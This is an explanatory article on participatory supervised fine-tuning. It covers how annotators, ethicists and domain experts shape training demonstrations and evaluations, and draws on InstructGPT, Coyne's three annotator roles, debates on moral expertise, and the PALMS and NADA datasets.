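# Participatory supervised fine-tuning: involving annotators, ethicists and domain experts in training data and evaluation

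## What is participatory supervised fine-tuning?

Participatory supervised fine-tuning is a way of training a language model in which people outside the development team help decide how the model should answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training stage in which someone writes the answer a good model would give to a request, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. In a participatory project, outsiders may help draft the principles behind those answers, write the answers themselves, or choose the tests for the finished model. They include annotators (anyone who writes, edits, labels or rates training or test material), ethicists (people trained in moral philosophy, applied ethics, or a religious or legal tradition of moral reasoning) and domain experts (people with recognised knowledge of a field, whether from training or from lived experience, such as a patient's experience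 of an illness).

How participatory an SFT project is depends on how much its contributors decide, since ordinary SFT also relies on people to write examples. A patients' group that rewrites the specification for those examples changes what the model will learn, while a contractor who writes a thousand answers to someone else's specification supplies only labour.

### How a model learns from examples

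A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of building one, called pre-training, developers adjust the network to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model holds a good deal of information about language and the world but does not reliably answer requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with a prompt they picked for the purpose. When they asked OpenAI's pre-trained model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead. Everything a developer does to the model after pre-training is called post-training, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT)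 is usually the first step.

The unit of SFT is the demonstration, one prompt with one desired answer. For each demonstration the training software computes a loss, a number that training then pushes down. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

where *p* is the prompt, *r*₁ to *r*_L are the tokens of the written answer, and *r*_{<t} stands for the answer's tokens before position *t*. In words: take the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, take the logarithm, add the logarithms up and reverse the sign. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

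The loss therefore rewards imitation of the writer's wording, token by token. It has no term for truth or safety. Training teaches the model to reproduce a wrong dose in a demonstration just as it would a right one, and a demonstration doesn't show which other answers would have been bad. Yang and colleagues compare the process to a student learning from a teacher and conclude that its success depends heavily on the quality and diversity of the data. The people who write the answers, or tell the writers what to write, directly influence the result.

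Preference training works from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better, which yields a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises the following quantity, averaged over all pairs:

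$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a fixed reference, usually the model after SFT. *h*(*y*) is how much higher the log-probability of answer *y* is under π_θ than under π_ref. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

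Participants who write demonstrations can give any answer they like, but those who annotate preference pairs usually choose between answers a model has already produced. If both answers are poor, the preferred one is poor too. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. That may be one reason much of the participatory work closest to SFT has gathered preferences instead.

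### One question, seven decisions

Suppose a patient types, "My blood pressure tablets make me dizzy. Can I stop taking them?" Before this question can become a demonstration, somebody has to make at least seven decisions.

The first step is to decide on principles, such as whether the model should answer directly or send the patient to a doctor when they ask about stopping their tablets, and how much the patient's wish to stop should count against the risk. A written set of such rulings is a normative framework. The next step is to choose the prompts, which determines whether the training set contains the question at all, and whether it is worded as a patient, a carer or someone who cannot afford the next packet would ask it. Somebody then picks the people who write the answers. A pharmacist would probably begin with the medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly, while a person who has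 taken the tablets for twenty years might begin with how to get the prescription changed. Both answers could be sound, and the model will learn to imitate whichever one is included in the training data.

Review determines who may edit or reject a draft and whether the writer sees it again. Aggregation is the rule that turns several people's judgments into one training or test signal. If three reviewers approve an answer and two find it condescending, a majority vote keeps the answer and the two objections disappear from the data. The metrics define success, which might be medical accuracy or the share of patients who understand what to do next. Release comes last and determines who gets the model and whether bad results on questions like this one can hold it back.

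Developers normally delegate the writing of training examples but keep most other decisions. In a survey from Stanford University, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that annotators apply the labels, while project managers or clients with authority over the annotators often select the values that the labels express.

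### InstructGPT's arrangement

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI, is an unusually detailed example of this division. They started with GPT-3, trained it with SFT on demonstrations that contractors had written, and then with RLHF on the contractors' rankings of model outputs.

| Decision | Who made it for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers wrote the labelling instructions and revised them as the project went on |
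| Prompts | Contractors' prompts supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT training examples, and customers' prompts the other 1,430 |
| Writers | Researchers selected about 40 contractors |
| Review | Researchers gave feedback and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room |
| Aggregation | A single contractor labelled most comparisons, so there was seldom anything to combine |
| Metrics | Researchers chose them; the main one was the contractors' own preference ratings |
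| Release | OpenAI |

The contractors influenced the SFT model, which learned from their sentences, but the researchers decided which qualities to prioritise. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, contractors could still prefer a much more helpful answer to one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes fields such as medical advice, which would include the dizzy patient's question. The researchers also generally told contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, so a hard question about a medicine could drop out of the evaluation without a pharmacist seeing it.

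The selection process had a similar effect. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. They also scored each candidate's trial demonstrations on a seven-point scale. For legal reasons, the researchers could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

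Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, besides the contractors' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Customers had some say through the prompts they sent, but OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

The arrangement can still be defended. A small team made close communication possible, and contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also doubted that wider participation could fully solve the problem, because no single system can match everyone's preferences at once.

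Their paper gives one more figure that recurs throughout work of this kind: any two training contractors agreed on 72.6% of judgments. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa, the usual measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers agree on 70% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.50, or 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. If chance agreement for InstructGPT was also 50%, the 72.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

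Raw agreement can be misleading when most items fall into one category. If two reviewers each pass 90% of demonstrations, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% yields a kappa of only 0.17. Even a high kappa shows only that annotators apply a standard in the same way, and the standard may still be wrong. A team can raise kappa by hiring only people who share its view. Such selection does not seem to explain InstructGPT's agreement rate, because a separate group of contractors, who came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened annotators did, 77.3% of the time.

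### How post-training data are made in 2026

Since 2022, models have written a growing share of instruction data, the prompts and answers used for SFT. Ziems and colleagues describe this data as typically the work of a single organisation, and more than half of the organisations that develop models are in the United States or China. Some still pay for or organise human writing from scratch, as the software company Databricks did for its Dolly-15k dataset, but this is uncommon because of the labour involved. Many use templates to turn existing test sets into instructions. Others have a stronger model generate the examples, as Stanford researchers did with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for their Alpaca model. In the Self-Instruct method, which Yang and colleagues also cover, people write a small set of seed instructions and a model expands them into a large dataset.

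Preference data have shifted in the same direction. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against the list. A model then makes the preference judgments too. Ziems and colleagues argue that such methods move decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the judging model and whoever prompts it. Most of the datasets they name date from 2022 to 2024, so the survey is better evidence of the overall trend than of how any one laboratory trains its models today.

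A contractor for InstructGPT wrote a few hundred of the roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Today, a person who drafts a seed example or a clause of the principles may shape many thousands of generated answers, including the one about the tablets. But there are far fewer such texts to write, and a developer can easily write them all in-house.

### From consultation to control

*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), presents the participatory idea in its widest form. It calls for inclusion at every stage, from data collection to model design and evaluation. (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, psychologists' term for the populations that most studies cover.) The paper argues that AI should be *for* everyone, with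 even performance and culturally varied tests; *with* everyone, through diverse data and annotators; and *by* everyone, through a global body of developers. SFT falls mainly under "with". The paper cites a 2018 count in which 75% of the annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform were in the United States and 16% in India. As good examples, it gives two image datasets, MaRVL and CVQA, for which native speakers helped to choose the concepts, questions and pictures.

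Their paper sets out aims but does not test any such programme. It also leaves a gap that matters for SFT, because an annotation team from fifty countries can still be following a specification written by one company.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions of participation, including workplace design, deliberative democracy and social choice theory, to describe four levels of authority that participants can hold. At the lowest level, a developer *consults* patients by asking them to rank three ready-made answers to the question about the tablets. A developer who *includes* patients and doctors has them discuss and compare those answers, though the options stay fixed. A developer who *collaborates* with them lets them draft the candidate answers together with the team. Participants *own* the process when they shape its procedures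 as well as its outcome, including whether a model should answer questions like the one about the tablets at all. Delgado and colleagues liken this last level to "citizen control", the top of the planner Sherry Arnstein's ladder of civic participation.

They ask each project to state why it wants participation, what is open to change, who takes part and in what form. They do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. A project can have different levels of participation for different decisions. For example, a hospital might give patients full control over the choice of prompts but no say in the release.

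Delgado and colleagues then applied the scheme to 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods in AI design, and found mostly consultation. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the model itself, for instance its features or training objective, and only 8 involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI as the solution. Project leaders picked the participants for 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through interviews, surveys and similar methods, 57 did so only once. Only 3 of the 80 kept community members involved from beginning to end.

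These numbers describe AI design in general. They cannot give a rate for SFT projects, because the sample comes mainly from computing conferences and covers robots, recommendation systems and predictive models as well as language software. In a summary under the same title, two members of the team, Yang and Delgado (2024), separate participation in an application built on a large pre-trained model from participation in the datasets or design of the model itself. They consider it an open question how far outsiders can contribute to the underlying model. Participatory SFT tries to let outsiders contribute to that model without changing its pre-training.

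The team's interviews with 12 of the papers' authors help explain the pattern. Most of the obstacles were organisational: performance targets from above, short grants and pressure to publish. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues partly disagree because token involvement can displace real participation and turn into participation-washing, the presentation of a process as participatory when participants could not change its outcome.

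Under these pressures, teams turned to proxies. Some asked teachers to speak for children, or employees to speak for a demographic group they belonged to. Some had design specialists relay messages between participants and engineers, and one engineer recalled having "hardly got to talk to them at all". Other teams trained a model on participants' choices and used its predictions in place of their votes. An interviewee who had tried this for a resource-allocation system found that many participants' priorities had changed by the end of the exercise. They had first focused on their own access to the resource, but making the comparisons led them to think about poverty and other people's needs. A dataset of demonstrations can become outdated in the same way, because it records what its writers thought at the time.

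## Why involve annotators, ethicists and domain experts?

The reason to involve outsiders depends on what the developer wants from them. For example, a retired nurse might write an answer for a patient whose blood pressure tablets cause dizziness, and the developer might think the answer is wrong. If the developer hired her only to save time, the developer can rewrite it. If the developer hired her for her knowledge of medicines, the disagreement is a reason to check who is right. If she belongs to a panel whose decisions the developer has promised to follow, her answer may have to stand even if the developer still disagrees.

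Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers seldom say which they have in mind. His paper covers preference training and does not treat SFT separately, but an SFT team faces the same choices he discusses about whom to recruit, what to tell them, how to check their work and how to combine it.

### Extension, evidence and authority

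Annotators who *extend* the designers' judgment apply it to cases the designers have no time to handle. They should try to answer as the designers would. Coyne puts InstructGPT's annotators in this group because of the researchers' stated aim and how they screened contractors.

Annotators who give *evidence* tell the designers something they might not know, either a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether patients find a phrase insulting. Annotators need some relevant knowledge or training to give evidence about facts. For opinion, they can be good judges of what other people think or a fair sample of those people. One of Coyne's examples is Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, in which the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

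If annotators have *authority*, their judgment gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whatever the developer believes. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority, but thinks a group might acquire it if its members represent the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. He compares the group to a "mini-legislature". An obvious objection is that annotators answer to the developer, who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that work at arm's length from them and sometimes even supervise them. The comparison holds only if the developer actually gives up the power to discard results, and deleting a demonstration is much less visible than abolishing a government agency.

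The table restates Coyne's recommendations, with questions about the tablets in place of his own examples.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which answer best fits our policy?" | Designers' own labels, or agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this advice correct?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
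| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | "Would most patients find this condescending?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the model be allowed to give this answer?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Open to argument; majority rule is a starting point |

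Agreement is a poor check on opinion because the public itself disagrees. If 60% of patients find an answer condescending and 40% do not, an accurate sample will show low agreement (kappa), and a team that drops dissenters until kappa rises loses the finding that patients are split. For facts, Coyne points to the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If reviewers err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is more reliable than any one. For example, three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 78% of the time.

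### From rating answers to writing them

The same points about selecting and instructing annotators apply to SFT almost unchanged. A team that asks a pharmacist for the answer company policy requires should expect a different demonstration than if it asks for the answer she would give her own customers. Because she is not limited to ready-made answers, she can also raise points the designers would not have known to ask about, such as the cost of a new prescription.

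Validation is harder for written answers because two pharmacists who agree on every point will still write different sentences, so a team can't compute kappa on the answers themselves. It can compute kappa on reviewers' decisions to accept or reject an answer, or on single claims within it. Scoring trial demonstrations, as was done for InstructGPT, is the counterpart of checking labels against the designers' own, and Coyne counts it among the signs of extension. A developer who invited patients as representatives and then scored them in the same way would keep only those who write as the developer would.

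Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) differs most from preference training in how it combines annotators' judgments. In preference training, several judgments of one pair usually become a single label or a percentage. An SFT dataset can hold five different answers to the same prompt. On those five examples alone, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a fifth of the probability. If one answer contains a wrong dose, such a model will give that dose about one time in five when it samples in proportion to its probabilities. A team should therefore settle the facts before anyone writes the final answer.

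On matters of opinion, the team might want a model whose answers vary in proportion to the public's views, although each user will see only one sampled answer. A panel with authority can instead set a rule that every demonstration must follow. That seems better than letting each member write demonstrations as they like, since two patients with the same question could then get opposite treatment by chance.

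### Diverse or representative?

A developer who wants "a broader range of annotators" could mean a diverse group or a representative one. In Coyne's terms, a diverse group contains a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative group roughly matches the make-up of the population. Which one a project needs depends on the role it gives its annotators.

Annotators recruited to warn of harms should be diverse. A lorry driver might see at once that dizziness threatens his job, while someone who pays for each packet might worry about the price of a replacement. Once one driver has raised the point, ten more would add little. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. According to the entry *Social Epistemology* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Nancy Hartsock's early version of the idea credited this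 knowledge especially to marginalised people who engage in political activism. If so, a demographic quota won't guarantee this knowledge, and a project might do better to recruit through patients' organisations.

Annotators who stand for a public should be representative, because their proportions are what make them informative about that public or, if they have authority, justify their claim to decide. But a representative group can miss a minority. If 1% of patients have a rare kidney condition, a random sample of 50 patients has about a 60% chance of including none of them. A panel with five members from each of ten groups would include small groups, but its raw vote is weak evidence of what most patients think. Coyne mentions the view that small minorities should have some influence even when their numbers would not give them a seat. That view would justify reserving places for them on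 a panel with authority.

If annotators are meant to be an extension of the designers' own judgment, they need not be diverse or representative. Coyne observes that designers who want this would probably end up with annotators who resemble them. A project that wants both warnings about harms and a mandate for its rules could have a diverse group write demonstrations and look for harms, and a representative group vote on the rules.

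### Domain experts and lived experience

Domain experts have the clearest role of the three groups. Coyne uses medication dosage to illustrate evidence about facts, because it has an objective answer that the designers are no better placed to know than the annotators. A team should pick experts for their knowledge, ask them to use it, and treat their agreement as a good sign. Their advantage is limited to questions of fact. A cardiologist can estimate the risk of a stroke, but has no special standing on how much of that risk a patient should accept to avoid feeling dizzy.

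Relevant knowledge can also come from personal experience. Peer specialists have experienced mental illness or addiction and are employed to support others in similar situations. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users from Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, an organisation staffed and led by people with such experience. The researchers used unfinished comic strips to explain how developers build a language model, including the SFT stage. They then asked participants what might go well or badly if a model recommended services and activities during peer support.

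Many of the participants' worries concerned sound advice that the person receiving it could not follow. A model might recommend a service in a town that no bus reaches, a gym to someone who can't afford one, or eight hours' sleep to someone who doesn't know where they will spend the night. Wording also mattered, since peer specialists say "service users" and avoid "patients", which to them implies a clinical hierarchy. One specialist warned that some chat systems automatically call the police in a crisis over liability concerns, and that this can endanger the person who asked for help. The specialist wanted the first question to be whether the person is safe, and pointed to mobile crisis teams that send a peer with clinicians.

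That specialist also said, "we need to be involved in the testing and training from the beginning". Participants suggested that experienced peers write libraries of prompts, that developers use authentic peer-support conversations, and that peers and service users audit the system before and after release. Peng and colleagues call this principle "lived-experience-in-the-loop".

The study is good evidence that peers notice failures that an engineer, and perhaps a clinician, would miss. It can't show that their demonstrations would improve a model, because the researchers did not train one and the participants never used a working version of the proposed system. All the participants came through one organisation, which had already committed to exploring the technology. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that earlier workshops might have raised the question of whether to use a language model at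 all.

Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) argue that the debate about moral experts has confused expertise with authority. They base their own account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down as rules. One of the New Jersey specialists, for example, opens first meetings by asking what an ideal day would look like. An instruction to "be empathetic" would probably not lead a model to ask that question, but a demonstration can include it. SFT may therefore convey lived experience better than a list of principles.

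Participants claimed a say as well as knowledge when they repeated the slogan "nothing about us without us", but a right to decide needs its own argument. Sixteen specialists recruited through their employer would not meet Coyne's condition that a group represent the population. They could appeal to fairness because the technology would change their work, and Coyne lists fairness among the possible grounds of authority. Service users have at least as strong a claim on that ground because, as Peng and colleagues note, the model's errors would harm them directly.

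### Are ethicists moral experts?

Few people would object to a pharmacist correcting a dose, but letting an ethicist decide how far a model should respect a patient's wish to stop treatment is much more controversial.

In the middle of the twentieth century, several leading British philosophers thought it was not the role of ethicists to give moral guidance. Singer (2015) sets out their reasons in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a lecture that revisits his 1972 article "Moral Experts". A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, so philosophers can analyse them but cannot use that analysis to determine what anyone should do. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. He thought ethical theory could no more teach people to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight could teach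 them to play golf.

In an extract from *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer defends the idea of moral expertise. He argues that a person must gather information, decide what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias, and that none of this is easy. So he thinks someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time should reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone who lacks both.

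Singer's lecture gives a medical example of what the skill can do. The traditional doctrine of the sanctity of life holds that all human life is of equal worth, whatever its quality, but it permits doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness, on the ground that the treatment is "extraordinary" or its burden "disproportionate". Singer argues that these justifications depend on a judgment about quality of life, which the doctrine rules out. He accepts that a believer could restore consistency by forbidding the withdrawal, so his argument doesn't settle whether to give up the doctrine or the permission. An SFT team that wrote both into its normative framework could easily get contradictory demonstrations, and an ethicist could point out the conflict before anyone had written them.

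Some philosophers defend taking another person's word on a moral question. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) starts from the fact that people learn morality to different degrees. Children should defer to their parents, and the gap between them doesn't disappear the day the child becomes an adult. Some adults must therefore know more about morality than others, even if everyone has the same capacity to learn. He imagines being unsure whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel for a poor cousin who needs somewhere to stay. His friend Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, says it does not. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with accepting her judgment.

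This is a strong argument for deferring to somebody, but Gina is qualified by her generosity and need not be a philosopher. By the same reasoning, a team might defer to an experienced nurse or a peer specialist. The example also stipulates that he knows Gina is reliable, and sceptics have their best argument against this assumption. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, reports the main objections. Moral philosophers with access to the same information disagree widely. Michael Cholbi and others argue that even if one group of them were right more often, nobody has a generally reliable way to tell which group it is. David Archard adds that moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality, which makes it doubtful that philosophers can reach judgments the public cannot.

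Another group of objections concerns the person who takes the advice. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses the possibility that people should seek their own moral understanding, and that relying on others' verdicts could damage their character. A demonstration can partly address this worry by giving reasons with its recommendation, so that the patient can judge them. Identifying the right expert is a more serious problem for SFT. Unlike Sreenivasan, who chose Gina, users of a model did not choose its ethicist and may not know there was one.

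Mintz-Woo defends a more modest role that withstands these objections. He argues that moral philosophers are well placed to be "weak" moral experts, who know the positions that philosophers take seriously and can work out what follows from each, whereas a "strong" expert would know which position is correct. He also argues that they can help other people see the advantages and disadvantages of a theory before choosing it. He rejects Singer's emphasis on time to reflect, because a better expert, like a better chess player, should need less of it.

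Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that other people's moral testimony can never justify forming a judgment but can sometimes justify revising one. On that view, an ethicist would be more useful reviewing demonstrations than writing them, because her objections would give the writers a reason to reconsider.

In Coyne's terms, a weak moral expert gives evidence about what a framework implies. To give evidence about the right answer, an ethicist would need a standard that holds independently of anyone's opinion, and Ayer denied that such a standard exists. Coyne thinks it is a mistake to treat ethicists' judgments as evidence of the right answer where reasonable people persistently disagree and no such standard settles the matter. In those cases, ethicists deserve no extra votes on which principle to adopt, although they can still tell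 the people voting what each principle would commit them to.

### When the roles clash

A project can give its contributors more than one role, but some roles conflict. Coyne considers authority and extension completely inconsistent, because representatives must be independent of the designers and extension requires them to copy the designers' judgment. Extension and evidence also conflict in most cases, since annotators would be aiming at two standards at once. An exception is when the designers want the model to follow the medical facts. Extending their judgment then means finding out those facts, so they should hire pharmacists to do it.

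Authority and evidence can go together. Coyne borrows the political philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because jurors are chosen at random and because juries tend to find the truth. A panel of patients that hears from pharmacists before it votes would similarly combine authority with evidence.

Coyne describes three failures that come from an incoherent mixture. One is *self-defeat*, where parts of a process work against each other. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers wanted their crowdworkers' independent judgment but ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' judgment with the researchers'. He calls such cases minor and allows that the channel may have been practically necessary. The channel is also a problem if the questions are factual, because Condorcet's result depends on independent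 errors.

*Fragmentation* occurs when instructions leave annotators to guess their role. Under one passage of InstructGPT's instructions, contractors had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could judge this by company policy, personal conscience or community standards, and might not notice the choice. He suggests that this partly explains the low agreement among annotators that is common in the field, but he does not test this experimentally. In SFT, the model would then learn to imitate demonstrations written to different standards.

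*Misattribution* occurs when the developer's public account does not match the actual process. Suppose a company announces that patients decided how its model talks about medication, after its staff had removed every answer that departed from company policy. If the model's advice then injures someone, the company can blame the patients. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because blame appears to move to people who never had control. Participation-washing can involve the same false claim, which earns the developer credit for sharing power, but misattribution also helps the developer avoid blame.

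The risk of laundering gives developers a respectable reason to keep some decisions to themselves. Coyne notes that extension leaves responsibility entirely with developers, while evidence and authority spread it to some degree. A harmed patient may be better off facing one company that is clearly answerable than a company and a panel that each refer her to the other. A developer that agrees to be bound by a panel could reduce this problem by stating beforehand that it remains liable for the results.

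### Taking a medical question apart

Coyne's main advice is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the annotator role that suits each one. The choice depends mostly on the kind of standard that makes an answer right. He assigns factual accuracy to people who know the facts, offensiveness to people who can report a community's views, and political controversy to representatives of the public. He largely leaves style to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds.

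The question about the tablets involves all of these except the political one. Pharmacists can say how dangerous it is to stop a given medicine suddenly. A sample of patients can say whether a warning sounds condescending, and the developer can choose between a chatty tone and a formal one. That leaves the moral question of how far the model should support a patient who decides to stop despite the risk. Reasonable people disagree about this, so a representative panel could set the rule, and an ethicist could explain what each option would imply for other cases.

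The division is useful because it separates factual and moral judgments that a single writer would merge. Suppose one in fifty people who suddenly stop taking a certain tablet come to serious harm. That figure does not determine whether the model should write "do not stop" or "you can stop, but this is the risk". A pharmacist who writes "do not stop" has answered a moral question as well as a factual one, and a reviewer who checks only the facts will approve the answer.

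The panel's decision depends on the pharmacists' estimate of the risk. A panel that would let patients decide when the risk is one in five thousand might not do so when it is one in fifty. The pharmacists therefore have to report before the panel votes, and the panel should settle on a level of risk that works for many medicines so that it doesn't have to meet again for each one.

In SFT, someone has to combine the different groups' contributions into one text, and that person decides whether the danger or the patient's choice comes first. Preference training avoids this difficulty because annotators can rate the same pair separately for accuracy and tone, and the team can store both ratings. One solution for SFT is to give the writer a fact sheet from the pharmacists and a rule from the panel, then have each group check its own part of the draft, with the right to send it back.

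Coyne admits that separate processes need more computing power and that his proposal does not say how to weigh one dimension against another. He suggests using the same framework to decide who sets the weights, which might be the designers, people with evidence, or representatives. That leaves a similar problem, because somebody must first make that decision, and by default it will be the developer. He also cites experiments in which separate ratings worked better than overall ones, but they used preference data. It is still unclear whether the same holds for demonstrations, where one writer has to combine the dimensions in a single response.

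## How do experts turn ethical principles into training examples?

Before a principle such as "do not prescribe treatment" can be used in SFT, someone has to turn it into demonstrations. That person has to decide which questions the principle covers, what to do when another principle also applies, and how a good answer would read. In NADA, a Qatari project, scholars of Islam spent about a year on this work and produced 2,782 demonstrations. PALMS, an earlier OpenAI project, used only 80. The PALMS paper includes some of them with the instructions behind them, so it is easier to see there how a principle is turned into an answer.

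### From a principle to an answer

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes a seven-step procedure. A team picks sensitive topics, describes how the model should behave on each, writes questions, writes answers, fine-tunes the model on them, evaluates it, and goes back to fix weak points. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight topics, ranging from health to terrorism. On health, they decided that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment, and should oppose presenting unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical care.

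Seventy of the 80 questions were on broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten were on topics the model had handled badly at first. For each of these, the researchers outlined an answer and a professional writer turned it into prose. One of the ten was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" In the outline, the researchers called for referring anyone who wants medical advice to a licensed professional and not encouraging remedies such as essential oils. The finished answer begins, "It sounds as though you are worried for your safety", suggests telling someone the person trusts, and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline, but it does not mention a doctor.

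The writer had treated the question as one about abuse, where the researchers' position was that the model should encourage people at risk to seek help from the authorities. That reading was probably better, but the outline had not called for it. Two principles applied to the question, and the writer in effect decided which came first. The training file contained only questions and answers, so the model was trained on that decision and not on the outline.

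The writing also mattered. One of the researchers first wrote the answers herself, but the trained model's output was no better than her samples and tended to be more biased. The pair then hired the professional and asked for an encyclopaedic style, with no first person, anecdotes or feelings. Those rules probably improved the prose, but they would also have excluded much of what a peer specialist or long-term patient could contribute.

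Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the 80 examples. They tested each with 40 new questions, only six of which resembled a training question. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the written positions. For the largest model, the average on health rose from 3.20 to 4.56. The biggest gain, from 2.55 to 4.35, was on human characteristics and behaviour, a topic that several of the targeted questions addressed. The score on terrorism rose only slightly, from 3.26 to 3.47.

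When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and cast doubt on oncologists, while the fine-tuned model sent the user to a doctor and listed the usual treatments. The researchers thought even this list might count as medical advice. Control models trained on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia scored lower than the models trained on the 80 examples, so well-edited prose alone does not explain the improvement. After fine-tuning, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1% of its earlier level on 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge.

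### The NADA framework

OpenAI's developers wrote the principles, but in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) gave that job to domain experts. Their dataset, Normative Alignment Data (NADA), comes from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar and Ibn Haldun University in Turkey. Seven paid experts worked on it in three teams, each under a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. All seven had a doctorate or were studying for one, and their fields included ethics, Islamic jurisprudence and interfaith relations.

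The senior scholars wrote the normative framework and revised it throughout the work. It describes how to reason about a question rather than listing approved verdicts. An answer may draw on widely shared values such as justice, honesty and the avoidance of harm, as well as on the Qur'an, the Sunnah (the example set by the Prophet Muhammad) and the rulings of jurists. It should separate facts from moral judgments. It should also acknowledge disagreement among scholars and, when appropriate, identify which views are held by consensus, by a majority or by a minority. An answer may leave people free to choose where the tradition does. The scholars wanted the tradition's concepts to shape the reasoning, and did not count an answer as aligned just because it quoted scripture. They also wanted answers to challenge a question's assumptions when necessary.

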